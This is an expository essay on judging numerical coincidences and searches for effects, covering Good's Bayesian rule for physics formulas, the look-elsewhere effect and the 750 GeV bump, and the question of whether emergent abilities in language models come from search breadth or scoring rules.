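Wyler's formula gives 137.03608 for the inverse of the fine-structure constant, and the measured value was 137.03602, with an uncertainty of 0.00021. His paper had quoted a measurement of about 137.039, so the formula agreed better with newer data than with the figure he cited, which counted in its favour. Many theorists said they had trouble understanding the theory, but one thought it might well be correct, because playing with numbers would very rarely give such good agreement.

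Readers tested that last claim. In November, physicist Ralph Roskies's *A new pastime* described a program that multiplied powers of 2, 3, 5 and π, with whole and fractional exponents between −5 and 5. In under 30 seconds it found five more formulas that fitted within one standard error. Another reader pointed out that 4π³ + π² + π, which is much simpler than Wyler's formula, also fits.

In a letter printed alongside, Asher Peres estimated how many formulas like Wyler's should match by chance. Wyler's formula is the fourth root of 2¹⁹ × 3⁻⁷ × 5 × π¹¹, and its four exponents can be treated as the coordinates of a point on a four-dimensional grid. Larger exponents put the point further from the origin. Peres calculated that about one formula within a distance of 35 should match by chance, and Wyler's is at 23. The expected number of matches grows roughly as the cube of the distance, so the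 chance of a match at least as simple as Wyler's was about one in four, much higher than the theorist who thought such agreement very improbable had supposed.

Wyler replied that his formula, unlike the others, came from a symmetry of the equations of electromagnetism. Better measurements have since ruled out the formula, which misses the measured value by about 4,000 standard errors. One of the formulas from the 30-second search, 2^(5/3) × 3^(−8/3) × 5^(5/2) × π^(7/3), is about ten times closer.

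### Good's rule

Good wanted a way to judge a single formula without listing all its rivals. His rule of thumb for the strength of the evidence is

evidence = d − 0.217 × (s² − 1)

where d is the number of correct digits and s is the gap between formula and measurement in standard errors. The answer is in powers of ten, so a result of 3 means a Bayes factor of 1,000 in favour of the formula. The number of digits need not be whole. A formula accurate to one part in 50,000 has 4.7 correct digits, because 10^4.7 is about 50,000.

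The first term is there because a wrong formula could miss by almost any amount, so it would come within one part in 50,000 only about once in 50,000 tries. The second term comes from the bell curve of measurement errors. It is zero when the gap is one standard error, and it reduces the evidence for the formula by a factor of about 4.5 at two standard errors and about 54 at three.

Because the penalty rises so steeply, the rule depends on realistic error bars, and Good warns that physicists have tended to make theirs too small. For example, in 1971 Physics Today gave the proton–electron mass ratio as 1836.109, with an uncertainty of 0.011, which agreed well with Lenz's 1836.118. The modern value is 1836.15267, four of those standard errors above the 1971 figure. In 1971 the rule would therefore have penalised a correct formula by a factor of about 1,600 without penalising Lenz's incorrect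 one.

The initial odds also matter, and they are lower for complicated formulas. Good estimated complexity by ranking numbers and operations by how readily they turn up in physics, partly from a count in two articles but mostly by judgement. The number 2 comes first, 6 is sixth, π ninth and 5 thirteenth. The item ranked r gets a probability of 2/((r + 1)(r + 2)), which is 1/3 for 2 and 1/55 for π. Multiplying the probabilities for 6, π, 5 and the operation of raising to a power gives about 1 in 5.8 million for Lenz's formula. Good then adjusted this to 1 in 6,300, or a complexity of 3.8 powers of ten, chiefly to allow for everyone already knowing roughly how large the ratio is.

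The score in the table is the number of correct digits minus the complexity. It doesn't include the penalty for disagreeing with experiment, so it indicates how promising each formula looked if it fitted the data available at the time.

| Formula for the proton–electron mass ratio | Value | Correct digits | Complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6π⁵ | 1836.118 | 4.7 | 3.8 | +0.9 |
| 136 × 135 / 10 | 1836 | 4.1 | 4.4 | −0.3 |
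| 10⁴ / 2e | 1839.39 | 2.8 | 4.1 | −1.3 |
| 137² × 45 / 460 | 1836.10 | 4.5 | 8.9 | −4.4 |
| 137π × 1715 / 402 | 1836.1515 | 6.2 | 11.0 | −4.8 |

The most accurate formula has the worst score, because its author needed so many ingredients to reach that accuracy. Good published the second worst in 1960. Only Lenz's formula scores above zero. Its score of +0.9 corresponds to odds of about 8 to 1 in its favour, and Good concluded that it had been better than an even bet when Lenz proposed it.

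It was still wrong, because the modern measurement differs from 6π⁵ by 0.035, more than a million standard errors. Part of the problem is that the probabilities in Good's ranking add up to one, so the score assumes that the ratio has some short formula. Most theorists in 1971 expected the ratio to depend on the complicated forces inside the proton. If a short formula has only a 1% chance of existing, the odds change from 8 to 1 in favour to about 12 to 1 against.

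Lenz's formula still has admirers. A 2017 letter in Physics Today, *A reminder of the powers of π*, points out that it holds "to good approximation", and it is accurate to one part in 53,000. In Good's view, a theory might one day explain it as an approximation. He tried a small correction that brought it within one part in a million, but the corrected value was still 54 standard errors from the measurement he was using.

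Good did not rely on the score alone. His eight questions about a formula are, in full:

1. Did it agree with the measurements when its author published it?
2. Does it agree with the latest ones?
3. Has its accuracy improved or worsened since then?
4. How many digits are correct?
5. How simple is it?
6. How probable was it before anyone looked at the data?
7. If it fits now, is it likely to go on fitting?
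8. Does it belong to a set of similar formulas that also hold?

He counts a gap of up to two standard errors as agreement and a gap of more than three as disagreement. The sixth question is the hardest, and he answered it for a formula of his own in unusual detail.

### Good's bet on the neutron

The neutron is about 0.138% heavier than the proton. Good proposed that

(neutron mass − proton mass) / proton mass = 136α′ / 720

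Here 136 is Eddington's number, and α′ is an adjusted fine-structure constant. The usual constant, α, is the speed of an electron in hydrogen's lowest orbit as a fraction of the speed of light. α′ replaces that speed with its "rapidity", a measure of speed that is easier to add in relativity. This changes α by less than one part in 50,000.

Good estimated the probability of each ingredient separately. He used a factor of 1/3 for dividing by the proton's mass, since the neutron's mass or the average of the two would have done as well. He gave 136 a chance of between 1/10 and 1/4 of being a fundamental number. He put the chance that the denominator was a whole number for some unknown reason at 1/20 to 1/10, and the chance that this whole number was 720 at 1/20 to 1/5. Multiplying these gives a prior probability of between 1/12,000 and 1/600. He applied another factor of 1/3 for using α′, which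 lowered the range to between 1/36,000 and 1/1,800.

The measured mass gap, divided by the formula's value, was 0.9999981, with an uncertainty of 0.0000044. If the formula is right, the true ratio is exactly 1. Otherwise, Good assumed, the ratio could just as easily have been any other number. On these assumptions, the Bayes factor is the height of the bell curve at the measured value, or about 83,000. Multiplying this by the prior odds gives final odds of between 2 to 1 and 46 to 1 in favour of the formula.

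Good should have penalized the adjustment to α′ much more heavily. With the ordinary α, the formula missed the latest measurement by 4.4 standard errors. By Good's own rule, switching to α′ improved the evidence by a factor of more than 10,000, but he applied a penalty factor of only 3.

He also extended the formula to other pairs of particles that differ by exchanging an up quark for a down quark. He proposed that each pair's relative mass gap, divided by 136α′/720, is a whole number. Five of the six pairs gave results near 48, 2, 3, 6 and 2, but the sixth gave 3.54, which is not close to a whole number. Together with the neutron and proton, the six pairs had a combined Bayes factor of 17.5 million, and Good put the final odds at between 100 and 2,000 to 1 in favour.

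The eighth pair, two particles called B⁺ and B⁰, gave 0.26, with an uncertainty of 0.15. The nearest whole number is zero, but Good thought it unlikely that the two had equal masses. He excluded the pair because both particles contain a bottom quark, which is much heavier than the quarks in the other particles. The distinction is reasonable, but he drew it after seeing the result. Under his method, keeping the pair and ruling out zero reduces the combined factor from 17.5 million to about 240, far too little to overcome initial odds of at least 9,000 to 1 against. The measurement came from a single experiment, though, and he doubted its error bar.

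NIST now gives the ratio of the neutron's mass to the proton's as 1.00137841946, with an uncertainty of 40 in the last two digits, so the mass gap is 0.00137841946 of the proton's mass. With today's value of α, Good's formula gives 0.00137841329. The difference is about 15 standard errors, and by his rule the evidence against an exact match is now some 46 powers of ten. Nobody should take that number literally, but the measurements rule out the formula as an exact law, though it is still accurate to one part in 220,000.

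According to the Particle Data Group (2025), the 1986 value of the mass gap had an uncertainty of 0.000009 MeV, enough to hide the formula's error. By 1998 physicists had reduced the uncertainty to 0.0000005 MeV, and the formula was about 10 standard errors away from the measured value.

The physical argument for the formula has not held up either. Good included α because he believed that the mass gap depended only on electromagnetic forces. But the down quark is heavier than the up quark, which also makes the neutron heavier. *Strong-Isospin Violation in the Neutron-Proton Mass Difference from Fully-Dynamical Lattice QCD* calculates this effect at 2.26 MeV, with uncertainties of 0.57 and 0.42 from the two main sources. A separate estimate, which subtracts the electromagnetic part from the measured gap, gives 2.05 MeV, with an uncertainty of 0.30. Both exceed the measured gap of 1.29 MeV,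 so electromagnetism must make the proton heavier. Romiti (2022), in *The neutron-proton mass difference*, included both effects and got 1.73 MeV, with an uncertainty of 0.69, which is consistent with the measurement.

Good's odds could have been reasonable despite one failure, since a 2-to-1 favourite loses a third of the time. But some of his inputs were too generous. He gave 136 at least a 10% chance of being fundamental because he respected Eddington's intuition, though he acknowledged that experiments had refuted the testable predictions of Eddington's theory. If he had said 1 in 1,000, the final odds would have been between 5 and 43 to 1 against. He also left out the possibility that the mass gap was not purely electromagnetic, so his range of 2 to 46 reflects only the doubts he had considered.

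Writing the factors down was still worthwhile, because it lets others see where the estimate went wrong. Good wanted several particle physicists to make their own estimates. Someone who thinks an AI threshold matches a special number could ask colleagues for their estimates before showing them the match.

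## Counting the chances a search had to find a jump

People can search through curves as well as formulas. Someone who plots 200 scaling curves and publishes the steepest has had 200 chances to find a jump, but a reader who sees only that curve can't know this. An AI model that guesses at 20 yes-or-no questions gets 15 or more right about 2.1% of the time, so over 200 such tests it should score that well on about four. Plotted beside smaller models that got half right, each of those four scores would look like a new ability.

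### False alarms in 200 tests

Suppose a researcher compares each task's curve with a smooth rise and calls it a jump if the p-value is below a chosen level α, say 5%. If a task has no jump, the test gives a false alarm with probability α and stays quiet with probability 1 − α. If m tests are independent, the chance that all of them stay quiet is (1 − α)^m. The chance of at least one false alarm, known as the family-wise error rate, is therefore

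1 − (1 − α)^m

For independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm passes one half after 14 tests. With 200 tests, the chance of no false alarms is (0.95)^200, or about 0.000035, so at least one is almost certain. The expected number of false alarms is 200 × 0.05, or ten.

Results on real tasks are correlated, because the same models take all of them. If the largest model in a family had an unusually lucky training run, many curves will bend upwards at the same point. The expected number of false alarms is still ten, but they tend to occur together, so a search may find hardly any or dozens.

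A benchmark can also contain far fewer independent signals than questions. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates the number of independent signals in several benchmarks from how a population of models does on each question. The estimates are about 29 for BigCodeBench, a programming test, about 8 for SWE-bench, which uses real software bugs, and 1.5 for BFCL, which tests whether models can call software functions correctly. These figures change with the models included, so they aren't suitable values for m, but they are a reason not to count every question or task as a separate chance.

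### Two corrections

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction:

1. Choose an acceptable family-wise error rate, such as 5%.
2. Divide it by the number of tests.
3. Accept only the p-values at or below the result.

For 200 tasks, the p-value cutoff for each test is 0.00025, which is 5% divided by 200. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% however the tests depend on one another, but it is so strict that it also misses many real effects.

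The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results one accepts:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value of rank k a threshold of α × k/m.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Accept that result and every one ranked before it.

The table applies both to eight invented p-values at the 5% level, where the Bonferroni bar is 0.00625.

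| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | accept | accept |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.0125 | reject | accept |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.01875 | reject | accept |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.025 | reject | accept |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.03125 | reject | reject |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.0375 | reject | reject |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.04375 | reject | reject |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.05 | reject | reject |

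Without a correction, the researcher would have announced five jumps. The Bonferroni correction leaves one, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure leaves four. The second-smallest p-value misses its own threshold, but it still counts as significant under Benjamini–Hochberg because the fourth-smallest meets its threshold.

Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, recommend choosing between Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg according to how the results will be used. If a laboratory is screening 200 tasks for ones that deserve a closer look, it can tolerate a few false alarms, and Benjamini–Hochberg will miss fewer real jumps. If a paper's main claim is that one particular ability jumps, a single false alarm would make that claim wrong, so Bonferroni is the better choice. It isn't legitimate to run Benjamini–Hochberg, pick the most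 interesting accepted result and claim 95% confidence in it, because the guarantee covers the accepted list as a whole.

Benjamini–Hochberg also relies on the tests being independent or positively correlated in a certain way. A stricter version works under any kind of dependence. It divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 5.9 for 200 tests.

### The 750 GeV bump

Physicists call the same problem the look-elsewhere effect. An example came in December 2015, when ATLAS and CMS, two experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, both reported more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass near 750 GeV, about 800 times the mass of a proton. The reports caused a good deal of excitement, because a new particle that decays into two photons would produce such a bump, and the Higgs boson had first shown up in the same way.

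Particle physicists express significance in standard deviations, or sigma. In *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016), the ATLAS collaboration reported a bump at 750 GeV with a local significance of 3.9 sigma. Random variation would produce an excess that large at that mass and width about once in 21,000 tries. But ATLAS had no theoretical reason to look at 750 GeV specifically. It had scanned masses from 200 to 2,000 GeV and a range of widths, and would have been just as interested in a bump at 900 GeV.

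To allow for this, the collaboration simulated many sets of data with no new particle in them, searched each over the full range, and recorded its most significant bump. Comparing the real bump with these gave a global significance of 2.1 sigma, or about 1 in 56. Searching the full range had made such a fluke about 370 times more likely. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, call this ratio the trial factor. It depends mainly on how many bumps of the given width would fit in the search range, and it grows with the local significance. For CMS, *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) gives a local significance of 3.4 sigma and a global significance of 1.6 sigma.

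Theorists had written 10 papers on the bump by the day after the announcement, 101 by Christmas Day and 263 by the beginning of March, according to Strumia's *The γγ resonance at 750 GeV* (2016). *After the hangover* (2016), a physicist's blog post, put the total at about 500 by July.

The blog post's defence of the theorists has merit. Two separate experiments had found an excess at about the same mass, and once ATLAS had reported one at 750 GeV, an excess in the CMS data had to be near that mass to support it. Combining all the data gave a local significance of 4.4 sigma. If ATLAS's trial factor of 370 roughly applies to the combination, the chance of such a fluke somewhere in the range was about 1 in 500, which is fairly strong evidence. However, that figure covers only the search in pairs of photons, and physicists at the collider were also looking for new particles in many other kinds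 of data. CERN Courier's *A decade in LHC publications* (2021) counts 2,852 papers from the collider's experiments in ten years. If a few hundred of them were searches of this kind, one fluke at the 1-in-500 level would not be surprising.

By August 2016 each experiment had analysed about four times as much new data as it had collected in 2015. Significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, so a real particle should have given an excess of perhaps 7 or 8 sigma in the new ATLAS data, or a bit less if chance had inflated the first excess. Neither experiment found anything at 750 GeV. The CMS Collaboration (2016), in *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV*, reported that its largest excess was now at 620 GeV, with a local significance of up to 2.7 sigma and a global significance below 1 sigma.

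A strong result can survive the correction. Grosso and colleagues note that when ATLAS announced the Higgs boson, correcting for a search across masses from 110 to 600 GeV lowered the significance only from 5.9 sigma to 5.1.

### Why physicists ask for five sigma

By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery only at 5 sigma, which corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 3.5 million. Grosso and colleagues trace the argument for this threshold to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld, who wanted to know why so many newly announced particles had failed to reappear. He estimated that particle physicists inspected at least 100,000 places a year where a bump might show up. Chance alone would produce about 135 bumps of 3 sigma and three of 4 sigma every year, but one of 5 sigma only every 35 years. He wrote that anything smaller was, to an experimenter, "only a call for a repeat of the experiment".

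His colleague G. Lynch had written a program called GAME that hid an experimenter's real plot among a hundred plots simulated from a smooth curve. The first experimenter to try it picked two of the simulated plots as significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

Rosenfeld's bar was a rough allowance for a count that nobody could make exactly. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, argues that applying it to every search makes little sense. An experiment that measures only one quantity should not have to meet a bar meant for searches that look in many places. Lyons also adjusts the bar for plausibility, suggesting 3 sigma for a process that established theory already predicts and more than 8 for neutrinos that travel faster than light. Some of the margin also protects against underestimated errors, which matter much more in some experiments than in others. If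 the true uncertainty is twice the stated one, 5 sigma becomes 2.5, and the p-value rises by a factor of about 20,000.

Results that clear the same fixed bar can also favour opposite hypotheses as data accumulate. Lyons imagines an experiment in which the null hypothesis predicts 1 event, a rival predicts 10, and the experimenters see 10. The result is 5.2 sigma from the null and favours the rival by more than a million to one. They then run the experiment for ten times as long, so the predictions become 10 and 100, and see 31 events. This result is 5.3 sigma from the null, but it favours the null by a factor of about 100 million, because 31 is much further from 100 than from 10. The sensible conclusion is that both hypotheses are wrong, but the null is much less wrong. A threshold claim could fail in the same way, because a large enough test will show a scaling curve differing from any simple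 smooth formula by 5 sigma, even though the curve may be far closer to that formula than to a jump.

Grosso and colleagues would keep the 5 sigma bar but apply it to the global significance. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) suggests that the point at which one believes a result should probably be nearer to 3 sigma, once the look-elsewhere effect is accounted for. AI researchers have no such convention, and copying the number 5 would not help them much, because the usual error bar reflects only the number of test questions, while most of the uncertainty in a scaling curve comes from differences in prompts, data and training. Rosenfeld's reasoning is more useful to them, since it implies that the more places there were to find a jump, the stronger the evidence for any one jump has to be.

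### Counting the choices in a benchmark

The range of a search is harder to write down for a jump in a benchmark than for a new particle, because the searcher chooses the task, the scoring rule, the prompt, the model family, the quantity on the horizontal axis and the score at which an ability counts as present. BIG-bench has more than 200 tasks and, according to *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), 39 preferred scoring rules.

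Suppose an author with 200 tasks allows for only a few options in each of the other choices:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | exact match, or partial credit | 2 |
| Prompt | no solved examples, one, or several | 3 |
| Model family | three with published results | 3 |
| Horizontal axis | computation, or loss | 2 |
| Cut-off for "present" | just above chance, or half right | 2 |

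Multiplying these gives 72 versions of each task's curve, and 14,400 curves in all. The Bonferroni cutoff for 14,400 tests is a p-value of 0.0000035, or about 4.5 sigma. That is much too strict, because many of the curves show the same answers scored or plotted differently. The right cutoff lies somewhere between that and 0.05, which is much too lenient, but it isn't obvious where.

ATLAS's method can be used to estimate the global p-value. The researcher fits a smooth curve to every task, adds random variation of a realistic size, and searches the simulated results with all the options that were open in the real search. After a thousand repetitions, the global p-value is the share of simulated searches that found a jump at least as striking as the real one. The simulation has to include variation that affects one model on many tasks at once, or it will miss jumps that appear on several tasks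 together by chance. The work takes a few hours of programming and no new training runs, provided that somebody knows how much models vary.

The choice of cut-off can move a threshold as well as create one. GPT-3's three-digit addition "emerges" at 13 billion parameters if any success counts, and at 175 billion if the model has to get half the problems right. Wei lists an ability as emergent when performance is "well above-random", which leaves the exact level to the reader's judgement.

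Most reported jumps are probably not flukes. Wei lists 67 emergent tasks from BIG-bench, about a third of the benchmark, where chance at the 5% level would produce around ten. The larger models really can do things that the smaller ones can't. But a smooth improvement would beat chance too, so the list gives little information about how sharply abilities improved. Another 51 entries come from the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam, though these are not separate discoveries, since the next model in a family can be better at nearly all the subjects at once.

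How many chances to count depends on who is counting. Grosso and colleagues observe that a graduate student may count only the places searched in one analysis, while the head of a collaboration may count every analysis its members ran. A 3 sigma bump that is noteworthy to the student can therefore be unremarkable to the head of the collaboration. Physicists usually correct for the range searched in the published analysis and rely on the 5 sigma threshold to cover the rest. In AI, researchers can correct for their own search, but when a reader finds a paper because its plot is spreading on social media, that plot has been selected from the whole field's results.

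### The BIG-bench screening score

With hundreds of tasks to examine, it is tempting to let a formula pick out the sudden improvements. BIG-bench's developers devised one, which Schaeffer and colleagues reproduce. It takes a family's scores in order of model size:

emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the difference between one model's score and the next model's. The sign is positive if the highest score comes from a larger model than the lowest. With an odd number of steps, the denominator is the median step size, ignoring signs. The formula therefore compares the total change with a typical step, and its value is high when a few steps account for most of the change.

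If six models score 2, 1, 3, 2, 4 and 60%, the steps between them are −1, 2, −1, 2 and 56 points, and the median step is 2. The range is 60 − 1 = 59, so the emergence score, which is the range divided by the median step, is 59/2 = 29.5. Six models whose scores rise in a straight line have an emergence score of only 5, because the range is five equal steps.

Suppose instead that six models score 0.02, 0.1, 0.5, 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5%. Each score is exactly five times the one before, with no break anywhere. The steps are 0.08, 0.4, 2, 10 and 50 points, so the middle one is again 2. The range is 62.48 points, which gives an emergence score of 31.2, higher than for the sudden jump. If each model used ten times as much computation as the last, accuracy follows a simple power law, growing as computation to the power 0.7. On linear axes this curve bends downwards, because each extra unit of computation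 adds less accuracy than the one before.

The score has other weaknesses. It depends on the number of models, so a straight line through 11 models scores 10 instead of 5. It also breaks down when most of the steps are zero. If five models get nothing right and the sixth answers one question correctly, the denominator is zero and the score is infinite.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that a high value "only suggests emergence", and they checked their results against hand-labelled cases. Possible jumps appeared under at most 5 of the 39 scoring rules, which raises the separate question of whether the rules produced them. The formula is a reasonable way to choose tasks for a closer look. Using it as evidence would require knowing how often smooth curves reach the same value, and the second example suggests that they do so easily.

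### Choices that depend on the data

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who runs only one test, on a hypothesis chosen in advance, can still have the multiple-comparisons problem that corrections like Bonferroni's address. The problem arises if different data would have led the researcher to a different test.

*Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018) recounts an example about differences in mathematical skill between supporters of different political parties. An effect only among men could have counted as a finding, and so could an effect only among women. A researcher who sees the first pattern and tests only that one still had several chances to find an effect. Gelman (2014), in *questions about too good to be true*, adds that people can also choose the rules for which cases to include based on the data, without any intention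 to mine them.

In a scaling study, this might begin with a model that falls below an otherwise clean curve. The researcher investigates, finds that its training was unstable, and leaves it out. The instability is real, but nobody checks for it in the models that fit the curve, and some of those may have been unstable too. So m should count all the analyses the researcher might have run if the data had been different, and even the researcher may not know that number.

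One such choice can matter a great deal. *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation* (Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues, 2016) described the ordinary background of photon pairs with a more flexible function than ATLAS had used, and the local significance of the bump fell from 3.9 sigma to 2. ATLAS had tested whether its data needed a more complicated function and found that they did not, so its choice was defensible, but it made as much difference as the whole look-elsewhere correction. The null model for a capability jump has the same weakness, because it depends on somebody's choice of what shape a smooth rise should have.

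### Reporting the search, and judging one that nobody reported

A reader can estimate the number of chances only if the authors of a threshold claim describe the search as well as the result. They should report:

- every task, model family, scoring rule and prompt they examined, including those that showed no jump
- every model or task they left out, and whether they decided to do so before or after seeing its score
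- the cut-off for calling an ability present, and where the threshold moves if the cut-off changes
- both the local p-value for the published curve and the global one for the search, with a statement of what the search covered

Publishing all the curves is better still, because readers can then apply whichever correction they prefer. These steps are less necessary if someone named the task, the scoring rule and the scale at which the jump would occur beforehand, because there was then only one place to look.

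Most papers don't report how many chances the search had to find a jump, so a reader has to work backwards from the p-value. If a paper reports a jump with a p-value of 0.001, the family-wise formula shows that 52 independent chances would raise the probability of at least one such result by luck above 5%, and 693 would make it as likely as not. The reader can then ask whether the search could plausibly have had that many. If it used BIG-bench, the roughly 200 tasks alone bring the probability to 18%, before counting any other choice. If the researchers built one test for one ability and described it in an earlier paper, 52 chances would be hard to reach, and the result should be taken seriously.

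When even a rough count is impossible, a reader can still follow Rosenfeld's advice and treat the jump as a reason to run the experiment again, on new models and with every choice fixed. A cheaper check is to copy Lynch's program by fitting a smooth curve to the published points, simulating 20 plots from it with realistic noise, and shuffling the real plot in among them. If colleagues who haven't seen the paper can't pick out the real plot, it is poor evidence of a jump, whatever its p-value.

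## Checking whether the scoring rule produced the jump

A jump that stands out clearly from simulated noise can still come from the scoring rule. Suppose a model has to write a 50-token answer and earns credit only if every token is right. If it gets each token right 90% of the time, it will almost never earn credit, but at 99% it will earn credit more than half the time. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that most reported emergent abilities arise this way, because the models improve smoothly and the scoring rule turns the improvement into a jump.

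### From single tokens to whole answers

If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all L tokens of an answer right is

exact match ≈ p^L

The average number of wrong tokens is L × (1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. Token edit distance roughly measures this number by counting the tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer.

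| p | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 50 tokens | Wrong tokens out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 0.001% | 10 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 7.7% | 2.5 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 60.5% | 0.5 |

To bring in scale, Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that the loss per token falls as a power of model size. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of p, the formula becomes

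exact match ≈ e^(−L × loss)

This also limits how sharp a jump the scoring rule can explain. Exact match reaches 10% when L × loss per token is 2.30, and 90% when it is 0.105. The loss per token must therefore fall 22-fold between those two points, however long the answer is. If the loss follows a power law, a longer answer moves the rise to larger models but doesn't make it steeper when model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

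GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from under 10% to 80.2% with 13.6 times the computation. By this formula, the loss on its answers must have fallen at least tenfold, or by nearly half each time computation doubled. Loss on ordinary text falls by only a few per cent per doubling. Exact-match scoring can explain why scores stayed near zero across the smaller models, but on this estimate arithmetic also improved much faster than the prediction of ordinary text.

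The estimate is rough because errors within an answer are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and because the formula assumes that the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. If the model always writes the most probable token, a smaller improvement is enough, because it goes from always getting a token wrong to always getting it right as soon as the correct token becomes the most probable.

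### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first rescored GPT-3's answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems, using the four model sizes then publicly available (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters). Under exact match, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. Under token edit distance, scores for the same answers improved steadily with model size. Exact-match accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L predicts. With a larger test set, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, so small test sets are a second cause of false jumps.

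This is good evidence that the smaller models were improving while their scores stayed near zero. It is much weaker evidence that nothing jumped, because the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and a line across a gap that wide will look smooth under almost any scoring rule.

The second test was a survey of BIG-bench. Among the emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, jumps appeared under only four scoring rules. More than 92% of the jumps appeared under two of these rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the model puts the most probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues reason that a real jump should show up under every reasonable rule. But the 92% means little without knowing how often BIG-bench uses each rule. If BIG-bench used those two rules for nine tasks in ten, about nine in ten jumps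 would appear under them even if the rules did not cause them.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct check on Google's LaMDA, whose outputs BIG-bench had published. They took the tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score. This score is based on the squared difference between the probability a model assigns to an option and the outcome (1 if the option is correct, 0 if not). The jumps disappeared, although the tasks, models and outputs were the same.

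For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues set out to create jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs made steadily smaller errors as they grew. When the researchers instead counted the share of photographs rebuilt with an error below some cutoff, the networks appeared to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters improved gradually on single images, but their scores seemed to jump when they had to get several images right to earn a point. These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that one created the jumps in language models, and the researchers say explicitly that they are not ruling out emergent abilities in those models.

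### Users want the whole answer

Wei replied that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, so 37 and −2.591 are both useless, even though 37 is closer. Any scheme for giving them partial credit would be arbitrary.

A developer who needs to know when a model becomes useful, or dangerous, should score whole answers, because a program with one wrong token may not run. But the steep rise in that score then reflects the task's requirement that every token be correct, and the model itself need not have changed suddenly. This matters to forecasters because token-level accuracy can show progress before exact match does. On a 50-token task, a model family that has improved from 80% to 90% accuracy per token still scores about zero on exact match, but may be one or two model sizes away from succeeding half the time.

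### Could anyone have predicted the jump?

Wei's second reply is that finding a substitute scoring rule that gives a smooth curve, after the fact, doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the jump. I think of this as the forking-paths problem in reverse, because somebody who wants a smooth curve can probably find one among 39 scoring rules. Wei and his co-authors had noticed that loss on the correct answers improved in small models whose scores were still at chance, but they couldn't use this to predict when the scores would rise.

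Researchers have since produced some evidence that it can be done. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and found that accuracy on 12 benchmarks followed

−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

where C is training computation and A and α are constants for each benchmark. This is the shape that p^L gives if the loss per token follows a power law. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and used it to predict models trained with up to 6.7 times more. The predictions missed by 2.0 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A more flexible formula with a break in it missed by 2.5 points on average, though it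 did better on six of the 12 benchmarks.

However, Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. They showed that a rise continues predictably once it has begun, but they did not answer Wei's question of whether the rise could be predicted from the flat part of the curve.

The choice of smooth measure also matters. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) followed a single model, OLMo 3 7B, through its training and used the first 80,000 steps to predict its accuracy on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps. The typical error was 2.4 points for predictions from a measure tailored to each benchmark, 5.9 points for predictions from loss on general web text, and 5.5 points for predictions from computation alone. A smooth measure can therefore predict benchmark accuracy well if it is close enough to the task,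 at least within one training run.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tried to forecast a jump in scores using only models below it. On three tests, including MMLU, their method predicted the rise better than an ordinary S-shaped curve did. But they located the jump by eye on the full curve before deciding which models counted as below it, and chose the shapes of their fitted curves after seeing how the scores changed. One of those shapes was a fifth-degree polynomial, which can rise or fall steeply outside the range of the data. The method would be more convincing if it predicted a jump that had not happened yet.

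### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Wei's third reply is that some jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. On a BIG-bench task that involves converting text to and from the phonetic alphabet, the loss has a large kink. On some other tasks, scores under several partial-credit rules all rise sharply at the same model size. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), also found that tipping points remained at particular values of pretraining loss when they used continuous scores.

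Wu and Lo gave 56 models a continuous score based on the probability of the correct option. With this score, the jump on a set of Persian questions became a smooth rise, but scores on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply.

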